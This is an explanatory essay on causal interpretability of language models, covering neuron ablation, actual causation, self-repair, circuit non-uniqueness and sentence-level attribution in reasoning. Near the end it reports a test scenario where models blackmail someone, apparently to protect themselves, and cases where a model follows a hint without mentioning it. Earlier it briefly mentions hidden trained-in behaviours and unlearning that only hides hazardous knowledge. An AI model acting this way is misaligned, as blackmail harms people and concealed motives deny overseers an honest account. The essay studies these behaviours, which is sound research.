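The neurons that Shone and Dunlap identified generally stood for concepts related to the fact. This makes the answer easier to explain, since a list of twenty neurons about the Gospels, the apostles and biblical names (these subjects are invented) is much easier to understand than a list of twenty unrelated ones. A fact can therefore depend on many neurons and still have causes that a person can name. The brain cells that respond to one celebrity suggest the same possibility, since many such cells probably respond to each person.

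In the second part of the study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful in practice. They chose neurons by what activates each one and what it adds, using either an AI agent or a simple similarity search. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, the neurons' output vectors changed a model's behaviour about as well as directions that other methods learn through training.

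The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in a model through further training. In another test, Shone and Dunlap examined models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it.

Like the stimulation of single brain cells, steering shows what a neuron's output vector can do, not that the neuron ordinarily produces the behaviour.

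### Promoting a word, deciding it and being reserved for it

A neuron promotes a word if it raises the word's logit. It is necessary for the word on a given prompt if the model would have written something else without the neuron. It is sufficient, in the sense tested by patching, if copying its activation into a run that would otherwise produce another word makes the model write this one instead. A neuron could reliably promote a word without being necessary or sufficient for it.

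Suppose a neuron in the last layer adds 2.0 to the margin of "John" over "Luke". On a second prompt, the neuron is inactive and the model writes "Luke". The table shows what happens when a researcher removes the neuron from the first run or copies its activation from that run into the second.

| Margin from everything else, original prompt | Margin from everything else, second prompt | Original run without the neuron | Second run with the neuron | Necessary? | Sufficient? |
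|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | "Luke" | "John" | Yes | Yes |
| −1 | −5 | "Luke" | "Luke" | Yes | No |
| +3 | −1 | "John" | "John" | No | Yes |
| +3 | −5 | "John" | "Luke" | No | No |

The neuron does the same thing in all four rows, but whether it is necessary depends on the rest of the original run, and whether it is sufficient depends on the run that receives it. Neither is a fixed property of the neuron, so a result from one pair of prompts may not hold for another. Miller and Neo tested sufficiency by copying the " an" neuron into another run, where it supplied half of the margin. Dai and colleagues tested necessity by removing knowledge neurons from the original run, which made the right answer less likely.

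A neuron is reserved for a word in one sense if it promotes no other word, and in another sense if no other neuron promotes that word. The " an" neuron comes close to the first, apart from variants of the same word, but other neurons also promote " an". The plural neuron in BERT promotes a class of words. The "John" neuron seems to be tied to one name, but a computer program and an evangelist share that name, so the neuron alone can't explain which of them the answer refers to.

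A neuron can be necessary for more than one word, as the "say a capital" neuron was for the names of many capitals. A neuron can also promote only one word without being necessary for it. If a neuron promoted only "John", but "John" already led by 3 without it, removing the neuron would not change the word the model produces.

A researcher can estimate how much a neuron in a late layer promotes a word from a single run and the model's weights. Testing whether the neuron is necessary or sufficient takes more work, because the researcher has to run the model again and choose a replacement value or a second prompt. The neuron's output vector is enough to list all the words it directly promotes, but finding all the contexts in which it promotes them requires searching a great deal of text.

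## Whether an experiment singles out one cause

Suppose two neurons, A and B, each add 3 to the margin of "Austin" over "Dallas", and without them the margin would be −2. With both active, the margin is 4 and the model writes "Austin". Removing either one leaves a margin of 1, so the model still writes "Austin". Removing both leaves −2, and the model writes "Dallas". Neither neuron is a but-for cause of "Austin", although at least one of them must be active for the model to write it.

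This is a case of overdetermination. Philosophers have long discussed similar cases, such as a forest fire that lightning and an arsonist's match would each have started alone.

### Halpern and Pearl's account of actual causes

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual causation that covers such cases. In their 2005 version, a researcher testing A may first change other parts of the system, as long as the word stays the same while A works normally. A is a cause if removing it after some such change would alter the word. Here, removing B leaves "Austin" in place with a margin of 1, and then removing A brings the margin to −2. So A is a cause of "Austin", and by the same argument so is B.

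Halpern's 2015 revision is stricter, because it only lets the researcher hold other parts at the values they actually had. While B keeps its actual value, removing A doesn't change the word, so A is not a cause by itself. The cause is A and B together, and each neuron is part of it. The versions differ in what they call a cause, but the result of any experiment would be the same under each.

Hana Chockler and Halpern also proposed a measure of responsibility, which is 1/(k + 1) if k other changes are needed before removing the neuron alters the word. A and B each have a responsibility of 1/2. If ten neurons each add 0.5 to a margin of 3.0, as in the earlier example of "John" and "Luke", each has a responsibility of 1/7.

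In a language model, this definition counts too many neurons as causes. Suppose neuron C adds 0.95 to the same margin of 4 and neuron D adds 0.1. Removing A and C leaves a margin of 0.05, so also removing D changes the word. D is therefore a cause with a responsibility of 1/3, although it contributed only a thirtieth as much as A. Because there are hundreds of thousands of small contributions to combine, almost any neuron that raises the margin would probably qualify. The definition correctly includes A and B, which the but-for test missed, but a researcher still needs the sizes of the contributions to decide which neurons to name.

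Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, use a simpler account of causation from the philosopher James Woodward, in which something can also be a cause if changing it changes the probability of an outcome. Removing A lowers the share of "Austin" against "Dallas" from 98% to 73%, so A counts as a cause even though the model still produces "Austin" without it.

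### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

In the opening example, A and B were both active all along. An ablation can also fail because B is inactive until someone removes A. Wang and colleagues ablated the attention heads that normally did a task in GPT-2 Small and found that other heads took over. They called these backup heads.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this kind of self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they calculated how much its output directly added to the logit of the most likely token. They then replaced that output with the layer's output on other prompts and measured how far the logit fell. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, although one would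 expect it to be at least as large because the replacement also deprives later layers of their usual input.

This happened because later layers compensated. When the researchers removed attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before. Some late MLP blocks normally lower the logit of the most likely token, and they lowered it less after the researchers removed an attention layer that promoted that token. In the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. An ablation would therefore make a layer that directly added 2.0 to the logit appear to have added only about 0.6.

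It isn't clear why other parts of a model compensate when one part is ablated. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units, but the Chinchilla model also compensates, and DeepMind trained it without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training may occasionally break parts of a network, which would make it useful for other parts to compensate. They ablated whole layers, so their results don't show how often one neuron acts as a backup for another.

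A backup can look exactly like overdetermination. The table compares the opening example with a case in which A adds 3 to the same −2, and B adds 3 only if A is missing.

| Intervention | Margin if both are active | Margin if B is a backup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 |
| Remove A and let B respond | 1 | 1 |
| Remove B | 1 | 1 |
| Remove both | −2 | −2 |
| Remove A and hold B at its normal value | 1 | −2 |

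Removing the neurons separately and then together changes the word at the same point in both cases. Only the last row distinguishes the two cases. If B is a backup, A caused "Austin" and B did not, because B was inactive in the ordinary run. Halpern's revised definition gives this result because it lets the researcher hold B at its value in that run. McGrath and colleagues suggest using actual causation to decide which component is responsible.

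In a language model, holding B fixed only requires recording its activation in a normal run and writing that number back. Identifying the backup component is harder. A researcher could hold every later component fixed, but this would also block all of A's normal effects through later layers.

Later layers also counteract earlier ones in an intact model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's output pointed partly against the previous layer's. The cosine similarity averaged about −0.2 and went as low as −0.4. Two independent random vectors of 4,096 numbers would almost never have a cosine similarity below −0.1. If two successive outputs have the same length, a cosine of −0.2 means the second cancels a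 fifth of the first.

This pattern develops during training and is absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. So a neuron's direct contribution may overstate its final effect on a word, because the next layer may undo part of it. Ablating the neuron also removes that correction, so the ablation may understate the neuron's contribution.

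### The Lion King neurons

Cammarata's essay describes an ablation that did change the word. Qwen3-32B answered a two-step riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*, with "Scar", the villain. Goodfire used an attribution graph to find a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons, and with those ablated the model answered "Simba", the hero. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, reports that the probability of "Scar" was 0.24 with this group ablated and 0.91 with 18 random neurons from the same layers ablated instead.

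The comparison with random neurons makes it unlikely that just any damage of this size would have changed the answer. But the demonstration doesn't show whether the model needed all 18 neurons, or whether removing a different group would have had the same effect. Yavuz adds that the public account leaves out how Goodfire chose the group's size and what value replaced the neurons' activations.

Yavuz did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons, because the 32-billion-parameter model needed more memory than was available. The study instead used groups of 12 neurons in four models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. A group of 12 has 2^12 = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test every one. The study intervened only at the last token of the prompt, so it does not cover neurons at earlier positions.

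### A group that passed the usual controls

In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two lettered options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Yavuz picked 12 neurons from two layers for each question. Six had the largest effects when set to zero, and the other six had the next highest attribution scores.

Setting all 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the margin between the two letters by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons hardly changed it. The selected neurons' individual effects added up almost exactly to their combined effect. The pattern of effects was nearly the same when Yavuz rephrased the questions, and zeroing the group lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions. By the usual standards, this would be good evidence that the neurons help the model recall capitals.

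Yavuz then replaced the 12 activations with those from other capital questions, and the margin barely changed. Using the average over those questions made no difference either. The neurons' activations were almost the same on every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation from their average of 0.12. So zeroing a neuron changed its activation about twenty times as much as replacing it with a value from another question did.

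Both results are correct, as with zero and mean ablation in the "Austin" example. The answer depended on the neurons being active at all, but not on anything they contributed to only some questions, so they do the same thing for Paris as for Stockholm. One neuron in layer 14 had the largest effect on each of the ten questions, even after Yavuz swapped the order of the options, which also suggests a general role.

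Millière and Buckner list three conditions that philosophers commonly set for saying that an activation represents something. It must carry information about that thing, influence the model's behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and be capable of misrepresenting the thing. The capital group influenced the answer, but its activations were nearly constant, so it could carry almost no information about which capital was right. Someone who tested the group only against random neurons might have called it a group for capitals.

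### The smallest sets that change an answer

The second experiment was closer to the Lion King demonstration. Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located?", which requires first identifying France. The three models got nearly all the separate facts right but answered only 11 or 12 of the combined questions correctly in the main wording. For each model, Yavuz kept the 10 or 11 questions it answered with a clear enough margin.

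For each question, Yavuz looked for 12 neurons that would make the model stop at the intermediate answer if their activations were copied from a question asking only the first step. In the Lion King example, Yavuz copied activations from a question about who the main character is into a question about who killed that character's father. This set the neurons to the values they take when "Simba" is the right answer, rather than removing them as Goodfire had.

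| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Answer changed by patching all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Answer changed by patching 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest set that changed the Lion King answer | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Smallest set for the median question | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Questions with non-overlapping sets that each changed the answer | 3 | 7 | 7 |

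In the table, an answer counts as changed if the model came to give the first token of the intermediate answer a higher probability than the first token of the final answer. When the models wrote out their answers, 26 of the 28 began with the intermediate answer.

Changing the answer rarely required patching the full group of neurons. For eight of the 28 questions, a single neuron was enough. The effects grew gradually as Yavuz patched more neurons, and no particular combination caused a sudden jump. Adding up the single-neuron effects predicted the effects of subsets fairly well, although a subset's effect was usually somewhat smaller than the sum.

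These groups were also much more specific than the one for capitals. Their effects carried over to other wordings of the same question, but patching them on other questions typically removed only 9% to 18% of the margin, compared with 152% to 189% on their own question (more than 100% means the answer changed). Part of the effect, however, came simply from disrupting the neurons. When Yavuz filled them with activations from an unrelated two-step question, the margin still typically fell by 85% to 92%. The neurons therefore matter for "Scar", but the experiment doesn't show that they represent Simba.

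For 17 of the 28 questions, two sets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This is the opposite of overdetermination, in which removing either neuron alone doesn't change the answer. If, in the opening example, everything apart from A and B had contributed −4 instead of −2, the margin would have been 2, and removing either neuron would have reduced it to −1. Both would then be but-for causes of "Austin".

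The starting margin, a measure of the model's confidence, seems to affect whether non-overlapping sets exist. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a higher one. This finding is exploratory, because Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results and the easier questions may differ in other ways. But we would expect it if effects add up, because two separate sets can then each overturn a margin of m only if the group's total effect is more than 2m, a condition that is easier to meet when m is small.

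When a model has low confidence in a word, a researcher may find several small groups of neurons that each change the word, and reporting only one would make that group look special. There may be no such group when the model's confidence is high, which would fit Shone and Dunlap's finding that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

These results depend on how Yavuz selected the 12 neurons. The selection favoured neurons with strong effects of their own, so it could have missed others that matter only in combination. Yavuz also identified the non-overlapping sets from the margin, without checking what the models wrote. In the Lion King case, Yavuz checked four sets of four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, and the model wrote "Simba" with each one. But all four sets shared two neurons, which may be harder to replace than the others.

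Whole circuits can have alternatives too. Yavuz cites *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), in which Chen and colleagues found different circuits for the same task in large language models. Each circuit was small and faithful, and one had no indispensable connection.

### Eighty-five circuits in one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether an explanation that passes every test perfectly is unique. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute this. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether only the first is true and whether only the second is true.

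The network was small enough for the researchers to test every circuit, and they found 85 that computed the right answers with everything else removed. They then looked for logical operations that each neuron in a circuit might perform, such as "and" or "or", and kept every interpretation that fitted its activations. On average, each circuit had 536 interpretations. They also started from two algorithms instead of from circuits, and searched for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps when activations were swapped between inputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

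Larger networks had more explanations, with the median number of circuit readings rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Keeping only the simplest explanations did not reliably leave just one. Training a network on up to four logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, possibly because fewer neurons were left unused. Language models learn far more tasks but also have far more neurons, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

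The test for circuits was also fairly weak. Exclusive or has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. And a circuit only had to work with the rest of the network switched off. In Bushnaq and colleagues' work, the six subcomponents that produced "her" passed a similar test, but they failed when an adversary could partly restore the rest of the network.

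Méloux and colleagues also consider the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique, as long as it lets people predict or control what the model does. This is a good reply if someone only wants to stop a model from writing a certain word, since changing any of several groups of neurons might work. It is less satisfying if they want to know which neurons actually produced the word.

### Dead salmon and random networks

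In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to track the emotions in the photographs. The analysis made a very large number of comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that AI research has similar problems. It cites studies in which sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and other methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing.

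In the paper's own experiments, probes trained on BERT's activations could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance at every layer. But they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes trained on the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. Probes probably work on random networks because the words themselves carry much of this information, and enough of it survives when the network scrambles them.

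The proposed remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on networks that lack the mechanism in question. If b of B random networks score at least as well as the real one, then

p = (1 + b) / (1 + B)

is the chance of such a result if the real network is no different from the random ones. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

This exact test would not suit the Lion King neurons, because a random network could not answer a riddle about the Pride Lands. But Goodfire found its 18 neurons by searching for ones that mattered, so the same reasoning suggests that a fairer control than 18 random neurons would be 18 that the same search picked out for a different question.

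*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also works through a small case of overdetermination. Two units, A and B, each copy the same input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with only A, only B, or both gives the right output for every input. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B. Because the units are interchangeable, no rule that treats them alike can break the tie.

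But a different experiment, run on both A and B, leaves only one possible circuit. If the input is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the output becomes 1. This rules out the circuit with only B, where the output would have stayed 0. The same experiment on B rules out the circuit with only A, so the circuit must include both. More interventions can shorten the list of explanations but never lengthen it. In a large network, though, researchers don't know in advance which interventions would distinguish the candidates.

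### When the mapping does the work

Many researchers test explanations with causal abstraction, the approach behind the Stanford example of a network that adds three numbers. They map an algorithm's intermediate steps to the network's activations, then swap the values of the matched steps and activations between inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps after which the algorithm and the network give the same output.

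Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under certain assumptions, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm that solves it if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. In that case, this test can't show which algorithm the network uses. The most important assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for any output, each layer has some setting that would produce it. Both seem to be roughly true of language models.

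If a layer preserves the whole input, a powerful enough mapping can compute from that layer what the algorithm would do next, then produce activations that make the network give the matching output. This works whatever method the network itself uses, because the mapping solves the problem.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. In their task, two people find something, and the model has to name the one who receives it. If Juana and Kristi find a mango, "Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate step, which records whether the giver was the first or the second person named. They tested it on Pythia, a family of open language models, using a small neural network as the mapping. They reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which could not do the task at all. With linear mappings, accuracy rose roughly in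 step with the model's own ability and approached 100% only once the model was fully trained.

These results favour simple mappings. Copying the activations of chosen neurons from one run to another uses the simplest mapping, because the only thing to learn is which neurons to copy. Learned features usually depend on linear directions, which allow more freedom, but far less than a neural network does. But a model may store some information in a more complicated form, which a simple mapping would miss. In another of Sutter and colleagues' tasks, mappings to individual neurons generally gave the lowest accuracy. They conclude that there is no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping should be.

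Testing a mapping on new inputs gives some protection against overfitting. The proof assumes perfect knowledge of the network's activations, which Sutter and colleagues call a form of "extreme overfitting", and it doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a mapping from limited data. But when they measured accuracy on sentences kept out of training, the mappings for random models still passed. Those sentences followed the same patterns as the training sentences, so prompts of a different kind would be a harder test.

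### Which doubts better experiments can remove

Some explanations of why a model produced a word seem to conflict until researchers say which other word they are comparing it with. Neurons for Texas and neurons for capitals can both be correct answers, because the first group explains why the model says "Austin" rather than another state's capital, and the second explains why it says "Austin" rather than another city in Texas.

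Other doubts are practical, and good controls can resolve them. A single control is not enough. The capital group passed a test on new questions, but resampling its activations exposed the problem. In the Lion King case, a convincing test would involve resampling the neurons as well as removing them, trying the group on reworded riddles and unrelated two-step questions, and reporting the starting margin. Holding later components at their normal values would help show whether self-repair had hidden part of the effect.

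Testing every subset of Goodfire's group would also be feasible. Eighteen neurons have 262,144 subsets, which would take just over seven hours to test at ten runs a second. The 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for verb agreement have about 10^60 subsets, too many to ever test. Researchers can still estimate the effects of most subsets from those of single neurons if the effects nearly add up, as they did in Yavuz's groups. They would have to look for exceptions by testing a sample of subsets.

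Other doubts would remain even with unlimited computing power. If neurons A and B are each enough to produce "Austin", no further experiment can show which one really caused it, because the results of removing each neuron alone and both together already completely describe the situation. An experiment also cannot determine which contrast or replacement value to use, since choosing them is part of defining the question.

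Experiments may also leave open the choice between higher-level descriptions of a network. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which use different terms but make the same predictions. Two algorithms might likewise both agree with a network under every intervention anyone thinks relevant.

For a given prompt, contrast and replacement value, removing any chosen set of neurons still has a definite effect on the margin, which a researcher can measure.

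## From one word to a whole answer

Most of the experiments so far are about why a model wrote the first word after a prompt. People more often want to know about something in the middle of a long answer, such as the line where a calculation went wrong. By that point the model has written many words, and each has become input for all the words after it.

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a story that starts "Billy woke up in a". The next word could be "hotel" or "spaceship", and the rest of the story depends on which word the model picks. A neuron that made the model pick "spaceship" over "hotel" is also a cause of "planet" two pages later, even if it is inactive when the model writes "planet".

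A neuron's activity at one step can affect later words by two routes. It can change the word the model writes at that step, and attention heads at later steps can read what the neuron added to the stream at that position. To measure how removing a neuron at step 10 would affect word 50, we therefore have to decide whether the words in between stay fixed. If they do, the removal can act only through attention, but if the model writes them again, it can act through both routes, and the result can be very different. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), which deals with AI systems that act in many steps, points out that a step can have almost no direct effect and still have a large total effect because it changes a later step.

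Lindsey and colleagues found a good example of the route through attention when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed them there and activated a feature for "green" instead, the last word changed. The same intervention at any other position had no effect. The "rabbit" features also helped to produce "like", several words before the rhyme. When the researchers injected a planned word in 25 other poems, Claude ended the line with that word 70% of the time. They found such plans in only about half of the poems they studied, and they don't know whether Claude had no plan in the others or the method failed to detect one.

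### The part that chance plays

Models often draw their tokens at random instead of following the greedy rule. In the earlier example, the logits of "Austin", "Dallas" and "Houston" were 14.0, 12.0 and 10.0. If these are the only candidates, the model writes "Austin" in 87% of draws and another city in 13%. Every neuron has the same activation in every draw, so the neurons explain the probabilities, but nothing in the network explains why a particular draw gave "Dallas".

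This makes the counterfactual test harder to apply. If a researcher removes a neuron and samples again, a new word may be due to the missing neuron or to a different draw. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, solve this by keeping the randomness fixed. They sample by the Gumbel-max method, which adds a random number to every token's logit and picks the token with the highest total:

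token = the one with the largest (logit + noise), where noise = −ln(−ln u)

Each token gets its own u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With this kind of noise, called Gumbel noise, the model picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. The model therefore behaves as usual, but all the randomness is now in a list of numbers that we can save and reuse.

The table applies this to the neuron from the earlier example, with all numbers in the order "Austin", "Dallas", "Houston". Removing the neuron changed the three logits to 13.0, 13.5 and 9.0.

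| Noise | Totals with the neuron | Word | Totals without the neuron | Word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, −0.3 | 14.2, 12.5, 9.7 | "Austin" | 13.2, 14.0, 8.7 | "Dallas" |
| 1.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 15.5, 12.4, 10.1 | "Austin" | 14.5, 13.9, 9.1 | "Austin" |
| −0.4, 2.1, 0.6 | 13.6, 14.1, 10.6 | "Dallas" | 12.6, 15.6, 9.6 | "Dallas" |

The neuron was a but-for cause of "Austin" in the top row but not in the middle row, although the network did the same thing in both. Over many draws, the model writes "Austin" 86.7% of the time with the neuron and 37.5% without it. Removing the neuron never makes "Austin" more likely relative to another city, so any noise that gives "Austin" without the neuron also gives it with the neuron. Therefore, in 37.5/86.7, or 43%, of the cases where the model writes "Austin", it would have done so without the neuron. In the other 57%, it writes "Austin" because of the neuron.

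The same method works for the rest of a text. Chatzi and colleagues give the example of a model that writes that its favourite colour is blue and adds, "It is the color of the sea." If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and samples the rest with new noise, the model might thank the user for asking. With the original noise, it continues, "It is the color of lavender." Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at every step, because with only the same seed, the random numbers can end up at different positions when the length of the input changes.

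Usually nobody has saved the random noise used to generate a text. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) start with the finished text and draw noise at random from the values that would have made the model choose each of its words. This gives a range of possible counterfactual texts instead of a single one.

Ravfogel and colleagues used this method to check how precise some common interventions are. One edit to the MLP weights of GPT-2 XL was meant to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome. On continuations of Wikipedia sentences unrelated to the Louvre, the edited model's text differed from the original by roughly 10% to 15%. On 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris, only 54.6% of the counterfactual versions moved it to Rome. Other details changed too, such as the museum's founder, who went from "Bernard le Gendre" to "Pope Hadrian"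 in one sentence. The researchers explain that small differences in word choice build up quickly because each word influences the next.

Both teams acknowledge that the counterfactuals depend on the choice of Gumbel noise. Suppose "red", "blue" and "green" have probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. Instead of using Gumbel noise, a program could draw a number between 0 and 1 and write "red" below 0.4, "blue" from 0.4 to 0.8 and "green" above that. If it draws 0.45, it writes "blue". If an intervention then rules out "green", leaving the other two with 50% each, the same 0.45 gives "red", even though "red" has not become more likely relative to "blue". The Gumbel-max method would keep "blue", because it switches to another token only if that token has become more likely relative to the one first written. This seems closer to what people mean by "what would it have said otherwise?", but it is an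 assumption that no measurement of the probabilities could confirm.

The assumption is also less natural further into a text. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that the method always raises the probability of the token the model originally wrote. That makes sense at the point of the intervention, but forty words later the two texts may be about different things, and there is little reason why the original word at that position should be more likely in the new text.

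### Tokens that decide an answer

Another approach lets the randomness vary and measures how each word changes the odds of the final answer. Bigelow and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 on seven tasks, using 30 questions or story openings from each. They recorded the model's answer under the greedy rule. At every position, they substituted each alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, had the model write 30 continuations from there, and noted how each one ended. Analysing one answer took about a million tokens.

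For one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Until the 34th token, its most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. The 34th token was "Mia", the beginning of "Mia Sara", and almost every continuation from there gave Mia Sara as the answer. In a word problem about electricity use, the likely answer depended on whether the model wrote "by" or opened a bracket for an unnecessary aside.

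A statistical test found at least one sudden change in 63% of answers to a puzzle about the last letters of names, 43% of answers to exam questions on many subjects, 27% of answers to school maths problems and 7% of stories. It found none in a simple task about coin flips. But these figures cover only the text the model actually wrote. Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the model's chance of reaching the end without drawing a token that would have substantially changed the likely outcome. That chance averaged between 13% and 33% depending on the task, and was only 20% for the coin flips.

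If half of all continuations would lead to a certain answer, a sample of 30 will typically be off by about nine percentage points, which can look like a change of direction. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, therefore used 200 continuations per alternative, on 100 multiple-choice questions and two models with 8 billion parameters, generating 1.77 billion tokens in total. Most of the ups and downs in the odds of each answer turned out to be sampling noise. The odds stayed level or drifted slowly, apart from sharp changes at a few forking points. So decisive tokens exist, but they are a minority of the words in an answer. This has not yet been tested on larger models or longer answers.

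### Sentences that decide an answer

Reasoning models write pages of working before they answer, which makes single tokens an awkward unit to study. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues studied whole sentences instead in *Thought Anchors* (2025). They chose ten hard maths problems that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

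For each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it. They then compared the final answers that followed the sentence with those that followed a replacement with a different meaning:

importance = sum over answers of p × ln(p/q)

where p is an answer's share without the sentence and q its share with it. If a sentence raises the share of correct answers from 30% to 80%, its importance is 0.58. If it raises the share from 30% to 32%, its importance is about 0.001.

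Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than sentences that carried out calculations. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplied five digits by four bits each to get 20, which is wrong because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. In sentence 13 it switched to converting the number to decimal, and its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. The calculations that followed were necessary, but they were almost certain to appear once the model had written sentence 13.

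An older method stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. This method misses sentence 13, because the model has not done the conversion yet. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) used it on three newer models, so the results show when an answer becomes available, but not necessarily what led to it. Usually a single sentence took the model from no settled answer to its final one. Gemma 4 often reached its final answer after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The models then kept checking and doubting the answer, with almost no effect on it.

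To test this, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning. Changing 20% of the numbers after the decisive sentence left the answer unchanged in 95% of cases, compared with 61% for changes up to that sentence. The comparison is slightly uneven because in the second case they also cut off the later text, where the model might have detected the errors. When they altered half the later numbers, 28% of the answers changed, so the later text does have some effect.

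Removing a sentence may have no effect if the model makes the same point later, much as a backup head can take over from an ablated one. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled repeatedly until an idea stayed out of the rest of the text. They studied a test scenario in which models sometimes blackmail someone, apparently to protect themselves. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after one to four attempts, and their importance was only 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more, so the model's stated motive seems to have had little effect on what it did.

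For some answers, no single sentence of the model's reasoning is decisive. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that pointed to a wrong option. They picked 40 cases where the model followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied the opening sentences of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint, adding more sentences each time. As they added sentences, the model usually chose the hinted answer gradually more often, with no jump at any one sentence. The hint had slightly biased many small steps, including how often the model stopped to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when there was a hint.

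All of these methods except Scalena's let the model write new text. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, keep one text fixed and estimate how much each part raises the probability of later parts. This is suited to studying how the parts of an argument depend on each other, whereas resampling is suited to finding other ways the argument could have gone.

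### What sentences explain and what neurons explain

"It decided to convert the number to decimal" is a good explanation of why the model answered 19 and not 20. Anyone can understand it, and finding it doesn't require access to the model's activations. A list of the neurons behind "19" at the last step would be much less useful. It would probably show, correctly, that the model copied the result from a few lines above, but not how the model got that result.

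But the sentence itself still needs explaining. If the model had a 30% chance of turning to decimal conversion at that point, its neurons and attention heads made that chance 30% rather than 3%. Studying sentences also misses causes that the model never puts into words. Nobody could have found the plan for "rabbit" at the line break by reading the poem, and resampling would have shown only that the second line tends to end in a few particular words.

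Bogdan and colleagues consider single-step explanations "too fine-grained" for models that read their own output. One of their experiments links the two levels by blocking all attention to one sentence and measuring how the logits change in each later sentence. The results agreed only weakly with those from resampling, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences close together. Some disagreement is expected because blocking attention measures direct effects, while resampling measures total effects.

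### Asking the model

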